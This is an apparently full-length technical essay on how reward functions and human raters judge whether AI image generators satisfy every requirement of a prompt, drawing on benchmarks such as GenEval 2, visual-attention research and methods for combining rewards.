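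Many recent systems do average. The reward in *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) is the plain mean of yes-or-no verdicts, and both Arena projects use the share of questions answered "yes". In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang and colleagues take one arithmetic mean over the prompt's requirements and another over visual quality, then combine the two with a geometric mean. This limits how much visual quality can offset a poor match to the prompt, but it doesn't stop a high score on one requirement from offsetting a low score on another. If A and B both had a quality score of 0.90, A would still score higher, at 0.853 to B's 0.849.

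Some evaluations now use the geometric mean; *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), for example, reports it alongside the arithmetic mean. When Kamath and colleagues compared the two with people's all-or-nothing verdicts, the geometric mean ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time and the arithmetic mean 93.0%. The difference is small, so cases like A and B may be fairly rare in practice. But a generator in training will produce more of whatever its reward overvalues, so these cases may become more common.

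Checking each requirement separately doesn't ensure that an image must meet all of them unless the rule for combining the results also requires it. In the recipe from Ban and colleagues, an image loses any positive reward for preference if a check finds a known exploit, such as garbled text that the prompt didn't ask for. But failing one of the prompt's own requirements only lowers the faithfulness score, which the recipe adds to the preference score. An image that fails a requirement, such as one with a red bowl, can therefore still come out ahead if it is attractive enough.

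### Results that would support or undermine the view

If splitting a prompt into separate checks helps, it should beat asking the same vision-language model one question about the whole prompt, and its lead should grow as prompts get longer. Bhatnagar's result isn't a fair test of splitting because the whole-prompt question, which did slightly better, was compared with *GenEval*'s older detector rather than with separate checks by the same model.

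People who judge one requirement at a time should also catch violations that they miss or forgive when choosing between whole images. If they rarely miss or forgive violations in whole images, whole-output preferences contain more of the information a model needs than supporters of separate checks think.

Training a generator with rewards built from separate checks should raise its prompt-level accuracy more than training the same generator with preference-trained rewards. If the arithmetic above matters in practice, a generator trained with the product or the geometric mean should get more prompts completely right than one trained with the ordinary average, even if it meets no more requirements overall.

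## How accuracy falls as requirements are added

A generator could fail long specifications because it makes occasional mistakes with colours, counts and positions, and a longer prompt creates more chances for error. Or it might handle each requirement well on its own but fail when it has to meet several together. If occasional mistakes are the whole problem, any reward that makes single requirements more reliable will also produce more fully correct images, but if the generator struggles to combine requirements, a developer needs a reward that depends on whether they are met together.

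### GenEval, a test that generators outgrew

*GenEval* (2023) tests image generators on 553 short prompts in six categories: a single object, two objects, a given number of objects (two to four), an object of a given colour, two objects in given positions, and two objects of different colours. The longest prompts, such as one for a green bus and a purple microwave, have only four requirements. The best generator at the time, IF-XL, got 61% of images right overall, but no model got more than 15% right on positions or 35% on two colours.

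*GenEval*'s object detector matched human annotators' judgments 83% of the time, and annotators matched each other 88% of the time, so in 2023 a developer lost little by using the detector instead of people.

By 2025 this was no longer true. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgments of images from eight generators. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is older than the benchmark, the detector's score was about two points above the human score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the detector's score was 75.4%, which was 17.7 points below the human score of 93.1%. The detector also ranked Gemini below Bagel, a generator that people scored at 87.7%. In one image it misidentified a correctly placed toothbrush as a bird, probably because the photographs it was trained on show toothbrushes in bathrooms and birds in the sky.

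Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, and it hid how close generators were to solving the test. Developers were still reporting gains of two or three points on the detector's score, and some trained generators on its rules. Many developers now use a language model to expand a short prompt into a detailed description before giving it to the generator, which they call rewriting. With rewriting, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct, and at least 94.8% for Flux.1-dev, Bagel and Qwen-Image. So recent generators can satisfy a few easy requirements together.

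*T2I-CompBench++* covers a wider range of requirements. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes its validation set as 2,394 prompts in eight categories, which cover attributes, relations, counts and complex combinations. But the benchmark groups prompts by kind, not length, so it can't show how accuracy changes as requirements are added. Some prompts in its predecessor are also impossible to check, such as one Kamath and colleagues quote about an aged wine whose flavours "tantalized the palate".

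### Up to ten requirements

Kamath and colleagues designed *GenEval 2*, published in December 2025, to measure how the number of requirements in a prompt affects accuracy. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of requirements from three to ten. Templates combine, more or less at random, 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), nine relations, and counts from two to seven, which gives prompts like "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo".

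For half of the prompts, annotators marked each requirement that an image met. Only one person judged each image, but in a pilot, three annotators had agreed unanimously on 91% of 200 items. The best generator, Qwen-Image with rewriting, met 85.3% of requirements but met every requirement for only 35.8% of prompts.

Mistakes were much more common for some kinds of requirement than for others. Without rewriting, Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99.1% of the time and the right attributes 85.6% of the time, but it got only 70.3% of counts, 60.2% of positions and 71.1% of verbs such as "chasing" right. Gemini was better at positions (70.2%) and verbs (86.7%) but no better at counts (70.1%). Many of the attribute mistakes were binding errors.

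### Small errors multiply

Suppose a generator meets each requirement with probability $p$, and success on one requirement has no effect on the others. It then meets all $k$ requirements with probability $p^k$. At 85.3% per requirement, that is 62% for three requirements, 39% for six and 20% for ten. *GenEval 2* has equally many prompts of each length, so the expected accuracy over the whole benchmark is

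$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=3}^{10} 0.853^k \approx 0.38$$

The observed figure was 35.8%. The same calculation works about as well for the other three recent generators, all with rewriting:

| Generator | Requirements met | Prompts expected to be fully correct | Prompts fully correct, by human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 85.3% | 38% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 36% | 32.3% |
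| Flux.1-dev | 80.4% | 27% | 29.5% |
| Bagel | 76.8% | 21% | 22.3% |

This match isn't mathematically guaranteed. If all of Qwen-Image's mistakes fell in the same few images, it could get 85% of prompts right. If they were spread as widely as possible, it would get only about 17% right, assuming it met the same share of requirements at every length.

The calculation ignores differences in difficulty between requirements. With Gemini's success rates for each kind of requirement, an image of "two red cups to the left of a blue bowl" would be fully correct about 40% of the time. Using the average of those six rates for every requirement gives 43%, so uneven difficulty makes whole-prompt accuracy slightly lower than the simple formula suggests. Mistakes that occur together raise it. When a generator leaves out the cups, it also gets their number, colour and position wrong, so several failures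 fall in one image and more of the other images are fully correct. These two effects may roughly cancel here, and the close match is probably partly luck.

Gemini's results by length, without rewriting, show where the formula stops working:

| Number of requirements | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, by human judgment | 58% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
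| Expected from $0.844^k$ | 60% | 51% | 43% | 36% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 18% |

The two rows are close up to six requirements. With only 50 images for each number of requirements, any single figure could be off by several points. But from seven to ten requirements, Gemini got 27 of 200 images right while the formula predicts about 48, and that gap is too large to be due to chance.

Longer prompts contain more counts and relations, which are harder, but this explains little of the gap. For example, the prompt "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin" has ten requirements. Based on Gemini's success rates for each kind of requirement, an image for this prompt would be correct 18% of the time, but annotators found only 4% of images correct for prompts of that length. Crowded scenes therefore seem to make each requirement harder to meet. The effect could be small, since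 lowering the accuracy per requirement from 84% to about 79% in the same formula would produce the observed results for prompts with seven to ten requirements.

*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested requirements that interfere with one another more directly. Its prompts describe scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders with constraints such as "Every cube object has a sphere object behind it." Two people marked the objects in every image, and a logic program checked whether the marked scene satisfied the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro Image, a newer model than the one in *GenEval 2*, succeeded on 85% of prompts with one constraint, 48% with three and 20% with six. Compounding alone would give 61% with three constraints and 37% with six.

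Combining constraints does appear to add difficulty here, perhaps because moving a sphere behind one cube can put it in the wrong place for another constraint. Part of the shortfall could still come from harder constraints, since each combined prompt draws its constraints from different classes, and Gemini succeeded on only 53% of prompts in the hardest class. Each of the longer lengths also had only 25 prompts. GPT-Image-2, which Abraham and colleagues ran at a low-quality setting to save money, fell from 58% to 20% and then to zero, close to the 19% and 4% that compounding predicts.

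When requirements can be met separately, compounding errors on single requirements explain most of the drop. Gains compound too, which helps any reward that improves accuracy on single requirements. On *GenEval 2*, raising accuracy per requirement from 85.3% to 95% would raise the expected share of fully correct prompts from 38% to 72%.

If errors are independent, a larger share of faulty images break just one requirement as accuracy per requirement rises. For a six-requirement prompt, that share is about 65% at 85.3% accuracy and about 88% at 95%. As a generator improves, its training therefore depends more on a reward that responds to a single wrong colour or count in an otherwise correct image.

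### How automatic judges age

People are too slow and expensive to judge every image, so Kamath and colleagues built Soft-TIFA to estimate both kinds of accuracy automatically. It uses the ordinary average for single requirements and the geometric average for whole prompts. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers questions about each image. The questions come from the same templates as the prompts, so every requirement gets one. TIFA uses a language model to write the questions, which may miss some requirements in a long prompt.

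Soft-TIFA ranked correct images above incorrect ones 94.5% of the time (AUROC), compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. This is a fairer test of splitting than Bhatnagar's because the same vision-language model answered all the questions, but Soft-TIFA's advantage over VQAScore's whole-prompt question is small. With GPT-4o as the judge, VQAScore did slightly better than Soft-TIFA, at 91.2% against 90.6%.

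Splitting the prompt into separate questions made more difference when the judge was old. With Qwen2-VL, released in August 2024, VQAScore reached 87.0% and Soft-TIFA reached 93.0%. Under VQAScore, each of three vision-language models did well on images from generators older than itself and worse on images from newer ones. The decline was smaller under Soft-TIFA. Kamath and colleagues suggest that when images look unfamiliar, questions about one colour or one count are easier to answer than a question about the whole prompt. That seems plausible, but newer generators also make fewer and subtler mistakes, which would make the whole-prompt question harder even for a judge that had seen similar images.

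Soft-TIFA can fail too. In *LogicVal*, with GPT-4o answering the questions, its AUROC was 80% to 92% for images from two older generators, Flux.1-dev and Qwen-Image, but only 54% to 68% for images from two newer ones, Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT-Image-2. Guessing would give 50%. The older generators often left out or deformed objects, while the newer ones, which developers most want to compare, made mistakes like reversing a relation. GPT-4o is an old judge and these constraints are unusually abstract, so a current model might do better on ordinary prompts.

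An automatic score can also be higher than the share of prompts that people would call correct, because the geometric average gives failed images some credit that counts towards the benchmark score. The earlier image with the swapped colours, for example, gets 0.36. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image without rewriting scored 44.6 on Soft-TIFA, but people found its images fully correct for only 31.0% of prompts.

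### Image generators in late 2026

Automatic scores on *GenEval 2* have risen quickly. The table combines geometric-average Soft-TIFA scores that NVIDIA collected in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) with those in *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Automatic score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512, one attempt | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) | 59 |
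| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 68 |
| Qwen-Image 3.0 | 76 |
| GPT Image 2 | 81 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 with the GenRevisit agent | 84.3 |

The last row comes from an agentic system, in which a language model plans, inspects and repairs images over several steps. GenRevisit, the agent that Wang and colleagues trained, can generate or edit an image up to five times per prompt and averaged 2.6 attempts. Qwen3-VL-8B checks every requirement after each attempt, and the system submits the highest-scoring image. The benchmark grades that image with the same model, so some of the rise from 29.0 to 84.3 must come from choosing images that this particular model scores highly, including some it wrongly passes.

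That objection applies less to NVIDIA's system because it selects images with one of NVIDIA's own vision-language models. Its generator scored 31.7 alone, 52.6 with NVIDIA's agents, and 65.4 with agents based on GPT-6. Looking at the result and trying again evidently helps a lot, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

A loop of this kind can also raise whole-prompt accuracy above the level that independent errors would produce. *EPIC* (2026) checks each requirement and rewrites the prompt for another try. On *GenEval 2*, this raised a generator's share of requirements met from 79.1% to 90.3%, and its share of prompts fully met from 34.2% to 71.5%. If errors were independent, meeting 90.3% of requirements would leave only about 53% of prompts fully correct. The loop probably repairs most images completely, leaving the remaining mistakes in a minority of hard cases. Replacing its specialised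 checks with a general multimodal model lowered whole-prompt accuracy to 63.7%.

Comparisons between papers need care because some tables mix human ratings with Soft-TIFA scores. Wang and colleagues list verb scores of 86.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 56.1 for its successor, Nano Banana 2. This difference doesn't show that the newer model is worse, because the first score comes from the human study and the second from Soft-TIFA, which gives much lower verb scores than people do. For the four recent generators in the human study, the average verb score was 31.4 from Soft-TIFA and 65.0 from people.

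Other benchmarks put the leading generators in a different order. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,000 prompts, using a judge trained on more than 130,000 images that art-school graduates had graded. GPT Image 2 came first overall and scored 65.9 for matching Chinese prompts, against 61.3 for Nano Banana Pro. The scale gives 60 points for an ordinary pass and 100 only for excellent work, so these scores aren't the percentage of prompts each model satisfied.

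*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) makes its 801 prompts harder without adding many requirements. Examples include 23 dice that sum to 131, and a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. The automatic judge draws boxes and lines on the image before it answers, and it agreed with people on 95.3% of 365 questions. On the strict score, which requires every part to be right, Nano Banana Pro led the image generators with 23.9%. GPT-Image-2.5 reached 14.9% and GPT-Image-2 10.2%. Even the best generators can therefore fail a prompt with two or three requirements if each is hard enough.

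Much of the difficulty is working out what to draw. GPT-Image-2.5's accuracy rose from 14.9% to 33.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that draws by writing code, reached 40.5%, but its pictures had an automatic aesthetic score of 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

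## Whether human raters notice a violated requirement

As image generators improve, more of their faulty images break only one requirement. A rater comparing two images can penalise that fault only if they notice it. If the prompt asks for red cups and a blue bowl, and the rater doesn't notice that the colours are swapped, their choice doesn't reflect the error. A rater can also notice the swap and not mind, and the instructions in some preference datasets encourage this. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people notice such swaps, mostly using coloured letters shown briefly on a screen.

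### Seeing features and seeing what they belong to

The best-known account is feature integration theory, which Treisman and Gelade (1980) set out in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*. They proposed that people first register simple features, such as red, blue or vertical, across the whole scene at once, without registering which features go together. Attention then moves from one location to the next and joins the features at each location into an object. On this account, a rater who has registered only the features cannot tell the image with the swapped colours from a correct one.

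Treisman and Gelade tested the theory by timing searches. Six people looked at cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and pressed one key if they found a target and another if they didn't. The other letters were brown Ts and green Xs. In the easy condition, the target was a blue letter or an S, each of which stands out by a single feature. In the hard condition, it was a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts, so people had to look for a letter that was both green and a T. The last two columns below come from straight lines that the researchers fitted to the search times.

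| Target | Extra time per letter, target present | Extra time per letter, target absent | Time for 30 letters, present | Time for 30 letters, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue letter or S | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms | 0.54 s | 1.27 s |
| Green T | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms | 1.26 s | 2.41 s |

When one feature was enough to identify the target, people found it among thirty letters almost as quickly as on its own. Search time for the green T rose steadily with each added letter, and about twice as fast when no green T was present. This would be expected if people checked the letters one by one and stopped at the target, since they would reach it about halfway through on average. Two people continued for 1,664 trials, and their search times still rose linearly with the number of letters.

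Similarity alone doesn't explain the letter-by-letter pattern in the search for the green T, even though the green T resembles every other letter on the card and a blue letter or an S resembles only half of them. Treisman and Gelade tested this by having people search for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. That search was slower on average than the search for the green T, but the times did not rise in a straight line as more ellipses were added.

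When the card had only one letter, people found the green T as quickly as the easy targets. Binding is difficult only when people could mix up the features of several objects.

People also missed targets, even though they knew exactly which combination they were looking for. They overlooked the green T on 8.2% of the 30-letter cards that contained it, compared with 3.8% of those with fewer letters. In a second experiment, which used shades of green and blue that were hard to distinguish, people missed 20.7% of targets among 36 letters, excluding two participants who did even worse.

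Approving an image is most like the slow searches with no target. A rater can reject a picture after seeing one blue cup but has to look at every cup to be sure that none is blue, so correct images take the most checking.

### Colours on the wrong letters

If attention joins features, people who have no time to attend to each object should sometimes see one object's feature on another. Treisman and Schmidt (1982) reported such errors in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes one of their experiments. Participants briefly saw a row of three coloured letters flanked by two black digits. They had to report the digits first, which kept them from concentrating on any one letter, and then say whether the display had contained a target such as a red N.

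| What the display contained | Example | Answered that the red N was there |
|---|---|---|
| The target | red N, green X, blue S | 68% |
| The target's colour and shape, on different letters | green N, red X, blue S | 35% |
| The target's shape but not its colour | green N, brown X, blue S | 22% |

The last row gives the rate of ordinary errors, such as mistaking green for red or guessing. The extra 13 percentage points in the row above are the evidence for illusory conjunctions, in which people see real features in a combination that isn't there. That display has the same fault as the image with the swapped colours.

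In another of their experiments, which Henderson and McClelland (2020) describe in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, people saw four shapes that differed in colour, size and filling, and then a marker showed which one to report. People reported features of the other three shapes more often than features that had not appeared. This difference disappeared when the experimenters removed the digits.

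Prinzmetal's own experiment suggests that people actually see some of these combinations. Twelve participants looked at two rows of circles for an average of 80 milliseconds and said whether any circle contained a plus sign. When one circle held a vertical line and another a horizontal line, they wrongly reported a plus 22% of the time if the lines were in the same row and 15% if they were in different rows, although the lines were equally far apart. When both lines had the same orientation and could not combine into a plus, the rates were 7% and 5%. Five participants said without being asked that they had sometimes seen extra pluses or lines, although the experimenter had told them how many to expect.

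One patient, R.M., made these errors even when he could look for several seconds. He had Balint's syndrome, a disorder of spatial vision, after two strokes damaged the parietal cortex on both sides of his brain. He could name a single letter or colour, but when researchers showed him a red X and a yellow O, he said he saw a yellow X, as UC Davis reported in *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*. He also described colours as floating off to one side. The damaged region helps people tell where things are, which fits Treisman and Gelade's idea that features are joined by location. His case is good evidence that a person can recognise features without binding them correctly, but it is little help in estimating how often healthy annotators make binding errors.

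### Guesses, crowding and memory

Some apparent binding errors are just guesses. Henderson and McClelland estimate how many by counting reports of colours that weren't on the screen. Each display in their experiment used two of four possible colours, one on the target letter and one on the other letter. Someone who guesses the target's colour will name the other letter's colour a quarter of the time and an absent colour half the time. Suppose people name an absent colour 20 times in 100 trials and the other letter's colour 18 times. Guessing accounts for about 10 of those 18, which leaves about 8 actual binding errors.

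A larger difficulty is crowding, the way nearby objects interfere with one another when a person isn't looking straight at them. Henderson and McClelland argue that it explains most of the illusory conjunctions in the literature, since most experimenters placed the letters close together and away from where people were looking. In a 1995 study they discuss, such errors appeared whether the letters stayed on the screen for 150 milliseconds or 15 seconds. More time evidently doesn't help if the letters remain in peripheral vision, but an annotator can look directly at the cups.

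Errors between widely separated letters are harder to explain away, but they are also harder to produce. Several of Henderson and McClelland's first attempts failed, and they got the effect reliably only after closely copying a 1989 experiment. The errors depended mainly on whether the target letter lay just inside one of the digits, and the other letter's position made little difference. This fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that features mix when both letters fall within the same attended area.

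Part of the effect may also come from memory, because participants reported the digits before the letter. The errors disappeared when participants reported the letter first, and became less common when they learned the order only after seeing the display. In *Illusory conjunctions*, Navon and Ehrlich (1995) also objected that Treisman and Schmidt's conditions with and without the digit task differed in how long people saw the display, how soon they reported and how certain they were of the location. So the 1982 comparison doesn't isolate attention as the cause.

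Treisman said in 1988 that feature integration theory was "certainly too simple and also certainly wrong in some respects" (quoted in *How feature integration theory integrated cognitive psychology, neurophysiology, and psychophysics*, Kristjánsson and Egeth, 2019). Its main successor is guided search, and Wolfe (2021) presents the current version in *Guided Search 6.0*. People find many combinations of features faster than they could by checking every item, because they use one feature to narrow the search. Someone looking for a purple 2 can ignore everything green. In Wolfe's model, attention selects about 20 items a second and each takes more than 150 milliseconds to recognise, so people are recognising several at once. They can still recognise only a few items at a time.

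Vincent Di Lollo argued in 2012 that the binding problem is ill-posed. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, suggest that it may arise only from the belief that separate brain areas handle colour, shape and motion. They review evidence that neurons respond to several features together, and propose that the visual system represents combinations of features that naturally occur together. They also point out that artificial neural networks process images without an explicit binding step. That argument is less persuasive for image generators, which often put a colour on the wrong object.

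This dispute is about how the brain represents features. Either way, people often need longer to check which object has a feature than to see that the feature is somewhere in view, and this behavioural finding is what matters for annotation.

### Counting past four

Counts pose a similar problem. People can tell at a glance whether a picture contains two cups or three, an ability psychologists call subitizing. In a 1994 review, Lana Trick and Zenon Pylyshyn reported that each extra item adds 40 to 100 milliseconds to response time for groups of fewer than four, and 250 to 350 milliseconds for groups of more than four. They placed the limit of subitizing at about four items. Beyond that, people have to count, which takes effort and leads to more mistakes.

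A rater can recognize the smaller counts in *GenEval 2* at a glance but has to count to tell six rabbits from five. At these rates, counting twenty seagulls in each of two images would take about ten seconds, not including the time to check the rest of the prompt. A rater who doesn't count will see "a lot of seagulls" in both images and may choose between them based on something else, such as how the sky looks.

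### What carries over to annotation

Treisman and Schmidt's 35% error rate for briefly displayed letters doesn't apply to people who annotate images, so we can't infer from it that a third of raters will overlook swapped colours. The picture stays on an annotator's screen, and they can look directly at each object more than once. According to *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019), Treisman and Schmidt themselves observed that people don't experience such errors in everyday life.

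Simple checks are also quick. At the 67 milliseconds per item that people needed when the green T was absent, checking two cups and a bowl would take about a fifth of a second. Photographs are more complicated than coloured letters, and reading the prompt takes longer than the check itself, but any annotator can clearly do the perceptual work. It is uncertain whether annotators make these checks when they compare outputs.

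Raters can choose the image they prefer overall without noticing that it violates a requirement. In Wolfe's model, people take in the gist of a scene and some of its overall statistics without selecting individual objects. If the general look of an image is available this early, a rater may favour one image before checking which object is red, and nothing in the task requires a second look. A checklist question such as "Are the cups red?" at least directs the rater to the cups, though a bored annotator can still answer carelessly.

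Some faults are also easier to notice than others. A hand with six fingers or a cup that hovers above the table looks wrong even to someone who hasn't read the prompt. But if the prompt asked for two red cups beside a blue bowl, an image of two blue cups beside a red bowl looks normal, and a rater will notice the mistake only by remembering which colour the prompt gave to each object. Raters judging whole outputs are therefore probably better at catching flaws that are obvious without the prompt than swapped attributes or small errors of count.

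Unusual prompts may be an exception. Treisman and Gelade note that people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky, even when their attention is elsewhere, because they expect colours in their usual places. If a user asks for a blue sun in a yellow sky and the generator draws the ordinary version, the image will look natural, but the rater may remember such an odd request. Cups and bowls come in any colour, so neither the picture nor general knowledge does much to help the rater notice a mistake.

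Wolfe proposes that people stop searching when a "quitting signal" reaches a threshold, which they adjust in response to feedback. In Treisman and Gelade's first experiment, participants heard after every trial whether they had been right. Researchers who treat preference as subjective have no right answer to report, so a rater who overlooked a swapped colour is unlikely to find out. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, as in airport baggage screening. If the same applies to images, raters will overlook a larger share of faults as generators make fewer of them.

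### How far raters agree

The most useful direct evidence comes from *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which compares four ways of collecting human judgments. The researchers gathered about 108,000 annotations of images that four generators made for 2,000 prompts. Half of the prompts came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote most of the rest with a language model to test particular skills, such as counting or spatial relations.

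In the word-level template, annotators judged which words of the prompt the image matched. In the question template, they answered the scene-graph questions that Cho and colleagues introduced. In the third template, they gave one rating of how well the image matched the prompt, and in the fourth, they compared two images side by side. Wiles and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table gives averages over generators, or over pairs of generators for the side-by-side template.

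| What annotators judged | Prompts from existing datasets | Prompts written to test skills |
|---|---|---|
| Each word of the prompt | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| One question per fact | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| One rating for the whole image | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Two images side by side | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Annotators agreed least when they compared two images side by side, and alpha was below 0.5 in 6 of the 12 comparisons between generators. The study was about how well images match their prompts, not which images people like, so differences in taste are not an obvious explanation. Vague prompts explain only a little of the disagreement. When Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which annotators had agreed well in the other three templates, side-by-side agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.47 in one set and from 0.49 to 0.54 in the other.

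Agreement is similar in ordinary preference data. The 78.1% agreement between two people on HPSv2's test pairs is about 0.56 after correction for chance, which is higher than the side-by-side figures from Wiles and colleagues but lower than any of their averages for words or questions. This comparison is rough because the images and annotators were different. The 91% unanimity in *GenEval 2*'s pilot also suggests that people can agree closely on single requirements, though that figure isn't corrected for chance.

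Agreement can be lower even when annotators overlook nothing. Two images can match a prompt equally well, so any choice between them is partly arbitrary, while a question about the colour of a cup usually has a clear answer. Two annotators can also notice the same faults and disagree about which is worse. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since everyone might miss the same swapped colours. The figures show that one side-by-side judgment is noisier than one answer to a specific question, so developers need more annotators for side-by-side judgments to get an equally stable result.

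The template can also change which generator looks better. On the prompts from existing datasets, Imagen had the lowest average under the single rating, at 0.60 compared with 0.67 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. With one question per fact, Imagen scored 0.84 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last with 0.76. The two detailed templates also disagreed with each other. When raters judged word by word, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was again ahead, by 0.86 to 0.74.

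Some of these reversals come from reading too much into averages. SDXL had the highest average in all three single-image templates on those prompts, but it was about level with Muse in a test of statistical significance. Restricting the comparison to prompts that people judged consistently also removed many conflicts between templates, though Wiles and colleagues warn that those prompts may be easier. Splitting the judgment into parts doesn't produce one agreed ranking, so a developer who wants to know whether a generator follows its prompts still has to decide what to ask people.

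No published study appears to have measured how often people miss binding errors when they give overall preferences. Wiles and colleagues compared levels of agreement and rankings of generators, but did not plant known errors to see who caught them. Researchers could test this fairly simply by taking a correct image, swapping only the colours of two objects, and asking people which version they prefer for the prompt.

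The choices alone wouldn't show whether people noticed the swapped colours. If 80% picked the correct image, perhaps 60% had noticed the swap and the other 40% had chosen at random, with half of them right by luck. Or perhaps everyone had noticed, and 20% preferred the wrong colours. The researchers would have to ask afterwards whether each image had the colours the prompt specified, and compare the answers with those of a second group asked that question from the start. If the first group missed many more swaps, better instructions about what to prefer wouldn't be enough, because many raters wouldn't know there was a fault to consider.

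## Whether one score can carry a conjunction

If raters notice only some violations, each choice is weak evidence about the specification, but developers can collect hundreds of thousands of choices. These choices can produce a generator that meets every requirement only if a single score can represent whether all the requirements are met at once, people's comparisons contain enough information to recover that score, and a generator can learn from it. Any one of these conditions can hold when the others don't.

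### Writing "all of these" as one number

Representation is the easiest test. The earlier formula, with 5 points for a fully correct image and at most 1 for looks, already passes it. A developer can also use the product of the probabilities for the six requirements, which the logarithm turns into a sum:

$$\log(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_6) = \log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_6$$

A sum of log probabilities doesn't have to let one quality make up for another. The logarithm of a probability never rises above zero, so a requirement the image almost certainly meets can add very little more to the sum. But the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

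Preference-trained rewards have no such ceiling, because the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that one beats the other, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which grows without limit in both directions. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) gives an example with two reward models, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. One answer has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on each property. Another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. The log-odds add up to 4.4 for both answers, so adding the raw rewards ranks them equally. But if the two judgments are independent, the first answer has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both properties and the second has a 45% chance.

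Their solution is the log-sigmoid transformation:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \text{sigmoid}\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ the reward of a reference output on property $i$. Wang and colleagues call an output good on a property if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid of the difference is the probability of that preference, so the sum is the log-probability that the output is good on every property. The ideal reinforcement learning solution multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{u/\beta}$. When $\beta = 1$, this factor is the probability that the output is good on every property.

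Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward scale, so without a reference the log-sigmoid curve would flatten at an arbitrary point. In a test on helpfulness, neither subtracting the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid helped on its own.

The running example shows how much the choice of scale matters. Compare the image with swapped colours, which has a probability of 0.95 on four requirements and 0.05 on two, with an image that gets 0.70 on all six:

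| Score | Swapped colours | 0.70 on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-odds | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Sum of logarithms | −6.2 | −2.1 |
| Chance that all six hold | 0.2% | 12% |

The sum of log-odds ranks the swapped colours higher, and the sum of logarithms ranks them much lower.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small language model to be both helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a success if it beat the original model's median on both properties. Summing the transformed rewards produced more successes than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in best-of-n selection and in reinforcement learning. The two rewards were also close to each other more often. The gain in best-of-n is the clearest evidence that the summed score captures the conjunction, because selection leaves little room for the model to exploit flaws in the rewards.

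A gate is a simpler method. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum of criteria as the reward, but sets it to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5. In practice, the difference between a gate and a plain sum can be small. *FACES* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, found critical failures at a rate of 2.4% with a linear sum and none with a gate or a geometric mean.

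One objection is that a single number can't represent some orderings. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) gives the example of lexicographic orderings, in which a second criterion counts only when the first is tied. "Correct first, then beautiful" is an ordering of this kind. This is a problem when the first criterion varies continuously, because there are no gaps between its values in which to fit the second. A pass-or-fail verdict has only two levels, so the formula with 5 points avoids the problem.

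A single score can therefore represent a conjunction, but the log-sigmoid method needs a separate reward for each property. Wang and colleagues could train these rewards because raters had judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate datasets. Whole-output preferences don't separate judgments by property.

### How much a violation costs

In an invented example, two images look equally good, but one has the colours swapped. Raters notice the swap 40% of the time and then choose the correct image. Otherwise they choose at random. The correct image therefore wins 40% of comparisons plus half of the remaining 60%, or 70% in total. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is higher than the other image's by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

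Now suppose the image with the swapped colours also looks better, by 1.0 on the same scale. Its reward is then 0.15 higher than the correct image's, and the model predicts it will win 54% of the time. Best-of-n selection would rank it above the correct image every time, because selection depends only on which score is higher.

| How often raters notice | Correct image wins when looks are equal | Margin in reward | Predicted wins for a faulty image that looks better by 1.0 |
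|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 64% |
| 40% | 70% | 0.85 | 54% |
| 60% | 80% | 1.39 | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 2.20 | 23% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 3.66 | 7% |

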